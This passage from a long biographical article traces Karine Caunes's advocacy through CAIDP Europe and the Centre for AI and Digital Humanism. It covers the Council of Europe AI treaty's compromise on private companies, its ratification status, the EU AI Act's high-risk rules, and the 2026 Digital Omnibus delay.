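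The Assembly proposed no amendment on companies. Ævarsdóttir had supported Option A and would have settled for an opt-out with strict conditions, but she thought it unrealistic to renegotiate the compromise. The Assembly instead called on all member states to declare, when they ratified the treaty, that they would apply its principles to companies in full.

Caunes responded in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, which already calls her executive director of CAIDP Europe, the group's new organisation. She congratulated the Assembly "for listening to the voice of AI experts and civil society organisations" and called on the Committee of Ministers to adopt its recommendations before approving the treaty in May. By then this was probably the most she could ask for. But the Assembly had not changed the clause on companies, so the recommendations she endorsed would not have closed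 the loophole CAIDP had campaigned against in January. Closing it now depended on what each government declared.

The ministers adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. According to the official announcement, which CAIDP reposted, the text still exempts national security, leaves out national defence and calls only for states to assess the need for bans. On these points, at least, the ministers did not follow the Assembly or Caunes.

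### Was the compromise worth it?

Defenders of the compromise point to differences between legal systems. A treaty that dictated how to regulate companies would have suited the EU, which was about to regulate them anyway, but it would have kept out countries whose governments could not promise to do the same. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty said, so Europeans would lose almost nothing from a looser text, which might bring in more countries. Many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, therefore preferred wide membership to strict rules.

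The Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime is also built on general principles. It has lasted for decades, and countries far beyond Europe have joined it. Ævarsdóttir disliked the AI treaty's clause on companies but accepted that a treaty for countries on several continents needed flexibility.

The critics included several official bodies as well as campaigners. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, undermining legal certainty. The European network of national human rights institutions objected to phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and to the treaty's frequent deference to domestic law. Ævarsdóttir's strongest legal point was that European human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private companies. A new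 treaty that makes this duty look optional is a step back, even if the existing duty remains in force.

The companies' behaviour lends some support to the critics. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but Hoxtell notes that industry attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies had realised that the treaty would not create direct new obligations for them.

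Scholars have been slightly less critical of the treaty than the campaigners were. After comparing the published drafts, Stoyanova finds that the negotiators weakened its protections, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. But Stoyanova also argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the treaty's principles to interpret existing human rights law. The treaty could therefore be useful even if governments are not ambitious. Hoxtell thinks the compromises made the treaty more durable but less effective, and left gaps where AI poses some of the greatest risks to rights.

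The concessions attracted the countries they were meant for, in that the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have all signed. None has ratified, however, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees thought it highly unlikely that the United States would do so under President Trump. Europe accepted a weaker text to secure an American commitment that it may never get. The national security exemption is harder to defend as a way to win American support, because the Americans had not asked for it.

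### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). They are the EU, 15 European countries outside it, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June 2026, and the Council of Europe's news pages had reported no further signature or ratification by late November.

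Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. It declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. Within the EU, companies are therefore covered as CAIDP wanted, but by a law the EU had passed for its own reasons.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its own ratification would not count towards those three. It signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and a speaker quoted in EuroDIG's *Pre 02 2025* (2025) took this to mean that they would not sign or ratify separately. If the speaker is right, the three ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Hoxtell had expected EU countries to be the largest group of early ratifiers.

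The delay matters most for the clause on companies. Ævarsdóttir and the Assembly had hoped that reporting duties and peer pressure would gradually lead governments to cover the private sector. Both depend on the Conference of the Parties, a body of member governments that will not exist until the treaty is in force. The Committee on AI ended its work in 2025, and its successor is developing HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2026, local officials from 18 European countries went to Paris to learn how to use it.

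## CAIDP Europe and the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism, from 2024

On 21 May 2024, CAIDP launched a European organisation at a data protection conference in Brussels, with Caunes as its executive director. The Council of Europe's ministers had adopted the AI treaty four days earlier, and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day of the launch. Campaigners could still influence how officials, standards bodies and judges applied the Act, but they could no longer change its text. CAIDP Europe's *Upcoming events* advertised a workshop at the same conference for advocates preparing for the EU's move "from AI policy-making to AI policy-implementation".

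CAIDP Europe's *Who we are*, an undated page from the start-up months, describes the organisation as the "European branch" of CAIDP. It was also a separate legal entity, an international non-profit association that its founders created under Belgian law by notarial deed in April 2024. A board of six trustees approved its budget and strategy. Caunes led the research and policy work and a staff of five, who included a former lawyer at the registry of the European Court of Human Rights and a Swiss army officer responsible for national security and defence. Three of the five had completed CAIDP's training course. According to CAIDP Europe's *about us*, most of its money came from foundations, individual donors and, during the launch phase, CAIDP.

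Caunes initially stayed at CAIDP. When she spoke about the challenges of AI at a European University Institute alumni conference on 13 June 2024, the notice listed her titles at both organisations.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, the use of subliminal techniques to manipulate people, and emotion recognition in the workplace. These bans have applied since February 2025. The Act permits "high-risk" systems but regulates them heavily. A system can be high-risk either because of the field it is used in, such as hiring, education, policing or migration, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

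Suppose a company sells software to a national asylum office to help officials judge whether an applicant's evidence is reliable. This is a high-risk system, so the company must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document the design and allow officials to overrule the results. It can show this most easily by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which gives the people who write standards considerable power.

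The asylum office has duties too. Before it first uses the software, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This sets out who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system and what the office will do if something goes wrong. The system must also appear in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, but entries on policing and migration go into a section that only the authorities can read.

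A supplier whose product serves one of the listed fields may exempt itself from the high-risk duties if it concludes that the product poses no significant risk. Under Article 49(2) of the original Act, the supplier still had to register the product, so that outsiders could see who had claimed an exemption.

### Innovation and rights

CAIDP Europe published its programme as three "strategic priorities". Caunes was in charge of its strategy, but the priorities are unsigned, so they are the organisation's words rather than her own.

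The first, CAIDP Europe's *Strategic Priority 1*, attacks a "fake narrative" from the drafting of the Act that innovation and fundamental rights are inherently at odds. CAIDP Europe replies that, at least since the Enlightenment, people have measured innovation by how far it improves the human condition. This argument rules out a conflict by definition, because if only improvements count as innovation, a product that violates rights was never innovative. It does not address the complaint of a start-up that spends months on paperwork before it can sell a harmless product.

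CAIDP Europe is more convincing on the question of who bears the risks. It objects to treating rights violations as "collateral damage" of progress, because this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the asylum software wrongly discredits one truthful applicant in 200, a supplier might argue that the error rate is tolerable and that it took every reasonable precaution. CAIDP Europe wants impact assessments to use the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as their benchmark. The office would then have to ask whether the software violates that one applicant's rights, however well it works for the other 199. CAIDP Europe also wants violations to be punished and civil society to contribute to the assessments repeatedly, instead of commenting once at the end.

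### Standards and lobbying

The programme warns that standard-setting could become "an opportunity for BigTech to rewrite the rules of the game". Standards take years of committee work, and large companies can afford to send engineers to meetings that most campaign groups don't have the staff to attend.

CAIDP Europe's evidence on corporate influence comes from an earlier stage, the negotiations over the Act. It reports that members of the European Parliament registered 227 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 185 were with industry and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. These figures measure access rather than influence, and companies could be expected to ask for more meetings about a law that regulates them. But that probably does not fully explain why Commission officials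 met industry seven times as often as civil society.

CAIDP Europe promised to check the standards against the Act and to take "any necessary legal action" if they fell short. EU courts seldom let campaign groups challenge general rules directly, so a case would probably have to begin before a national judge, who could refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the judge in Susa did in *Simmenthal*.

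### Migrants and test cases

In the programme, CAIDP Europe argued that migrants should not become "guinea pigs" for AI experiments under the EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum, and undertook to press European and national authorities to stop illegal practices. The Act gives it little help with this. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not border posts, and the database entries on migration are secret, so a campaigner may not learn that a system exists.

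CAIDP Europe therefore also planned to test AI systems in concrete cases and to bring strategic litigation, lawsuits chosen for the precedent they might set. Its *Strategic Priority 2* names the Representative Actions Directive, an EU law that allows approved organisations to sue on behalf of many consumers. The directive covers businesses that break consumer law, so it would suit a case against a company whose chatbot manipulates its customers, but it would not help the asylum seeker, who would be suing a public authority.

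The same document addresses the national security exemptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty. CAIDP Europe could no longer prevent them, so it aimed to stop them from spreading to ordinary police work and to hold states to the existing case law of the two European courts. CAIDP Europe's *Strategic Priority 3* calls for supervisory authorities that are independent of governments and announces two research projects, one on the independence of national authorities and another on the Commission's AI Office.

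The European AI & Society Fund (2024), which supports campaign groups in this field, was also optimistic about enforcement work. It cited the EU's law on online platforms, where campaigners had helped shape how the law was applied and had begun working with regulators to hold companies to account. But it warned that the work takes skills and money. CAIDP Europe had a staff of six, including Caunes, for a programme that also covered elections, children's rights and climate change.

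### What CAIDP Europe did

CAIDP Europe's known work from its first year consists of submissions and talks rather than lawsuits. In comments on the definition of AI and the banned practices, it asked the AI Office to cover private companies explicitly and to acknowledge that "dark patterns" can be manipulative. It also warned that software can infer a person's race from language and culture. It supported its demands for transparency and human review with the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, which two articles in Caunes's journal had examined.

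CAIDP Europe's proposal that the Act cover systems with no autonomy, while still excluding "simple software", was less convincing. The Act's preamble describes AI systems as having some degree of independence from human involvement, and without that criterion it is difficult to distinguish them from simple software.

CAIDP Europe also posted its parent's recommendations on the November 2024 first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In the post, *CAIDP Comments on EU Code of Practice*, CAIDP asks for risk assessments of all such models before release, independent evaluators without conflicts of interest, and recognition of "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk.

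### The case for lighter rules

Industry groups saw the Act mainly as a cost. In its *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), KI Bundesverband complained of "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and smaller companies. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products, but a firm with ten employees and one product cannot. This argument is awkward for CAIDP Europe because it implies that strict rules may strengthen the companies the group wants to restrain.

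DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) made a broader case, citing an estimate that complying with regulation of every kind costs the EU economy around €500 billion a year, at a time when Europe needs far more investment to remain competitive. The Commission expected its proposed changes to save up to €5 billion by 2029, about one per cent of that annual cost, so the AI Act can explain only a small part of the problem DigitalEurope describes.

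The French and German governments were sympathetic to simplifying the EU's digital rules. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who hoped for "a big bold step in the right direction" on the eve of the Commission's proposal.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published that proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The practical argument for delay was better than the general one about competitiveness. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the harmonised standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Companies would have had to obey the high-risk rules before anyone had told them in detail how to comply. CAIDP Europe had worried in 2024 about what the standards would contain, but their lateness became a problem first.

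The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems in the listed fields, such as the asylum software, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

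Civil society groups had opposed the change from the beginning. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, dates from July 2025, four months before the proposal. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the plan deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Euronews, 2025).

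The sharpest dispute was over Article 49(2), which the Commission wanted to delete. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports that more than 50 organisations and experts asked lawmakers to keep it. By April 2026 the Parliament and the member states favoured a register with less information. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) objected that under both their positions, suppliers would no longer have to list the countries where they sold a system or their reason for exempting it. An outsider would most need to know that reason to challenge an exemption.

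Caunes is not known to have commented publicly on the Omnibus, and it is unclear whether CAIDP Europe or Digihumanism backed any of these letters. The 2024 programme suggests she would have sided with the critics, since it called for effective registration of high-risk systems and close monitoring of any cuts to the high-risk list.

The delay also disrupted the timetable of CAIDP Europe's three-year plan, which would end in 2027 if it began with the launch. Much of the programme depended on the duty to carry out impact assessments, which now starts in December 2027. The bans remain in force, so test cases against prohibited practices are still possible.

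### The Centre for AI and Digital Humanism

Much less is known about Digihumanism. According to CPDP's speaker page, Caunes oversees "global initiatives" there for democratic and rights-based AI governance, but the page names none of them. It is unclear who founded the Centre and when, what legal form it has, and whether anyone besides Caunes works there. The Centre has no known publications, projects or events of its own.

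The first firm date is April 2026, when the Council of Europe's new digital committee, CDNET, held its first meeting in Strasbourg. CDNET had replaced the Committee on AI in January and, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, looks after the AI treaty until the treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe's list of participants includes Caunes, as executive director of the Centre, among the representatives of organisations applying to become observers.

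The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) explains that 24 organisations that had observed the old committee kept their status through a written procedure, while new applicants had to attend a hearing. CAIDP was among the 24, and the Centre was one of ten newcomers admitted after the hearing. CAIDP had its own delegation of six at the meeting, including Rotenberg and Hickok. The Centre therefore did not take over CAIDP's seat, and the Council of Europe treats them as two organisations.

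The available sources do not establish whether the Centre is CAIDP Europe under a new name, its successor or a separate body. The two share a director, but that is compatible with all three possibilities. The hearing does not settle the question either, because the old observer seat belonged to CAIDP in Washington, so even a renamed CAIDP Europe might have had to apply as a newcomer.

As an observer, the Centre can comment on the committee's work, but governments make the decisions, as in the treaty talks. The committee is developing guidance on how public bodies should buy AI systems and how to consult the people those systems affect, which is close to CAIDP Europe's original concerns.

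### Digital humanism

The Centre shares part of its name with a movement that began at a workshop in Vienna in May 2019, when academics published the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism (Amsterdam Data Science's *Digital Humanism* gives a short history). The manifesto calls for technology that serves human values and needs, for regulators to intervene against technology monopolies, and for humans to keep making decisions that could affect human rights. The Digital Humanism Initiative, which grew out of the workshop, bases its approach to technology and policy on human rights, democracy, inclusion and diversity.

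The philosopher Erich Prem has both defended and questioned these ideas. His *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines* finds the 2019 diagnosis "still largely valid", even though it predates today's generative AI. His earlier article, *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), examines the movement from the standpoint of critical post-humanism, a school of thought that doubts whether humans should be the measure of everything else.

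CAIDP Europe wants to put the human "at the start, center and end of innovation", which is consistent with the manifesto. But many organisations use similar language, and neither this wording nor the shared name shows that the Centre is connected with the Vienna group.

### Her posts in late 2026

Caunes was executive director of the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism in April 2026, the best documented of her current posts. The Council of Europe's *Civil Society*, the committee's list of observers, has separate entries for the Centre and CAIDP.

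EIPA's biography still describes her as executive director of CAIDP Europe, editor of the AI and Democratic Values Index and an instructor on CAIDP's training course, but it is undated and may be old. It also mentions past work as an AI expert for UNESCO and the OECD. The Council of Europe's list of participants does not include her among the four delegates CAIDP sent to the Committee on AI in November 2025. This is weak evidence that she has left, since organisations do not send everyone to every meeting. It is unclear whether she still holds any post at CAIDP or CAIDP Europe.
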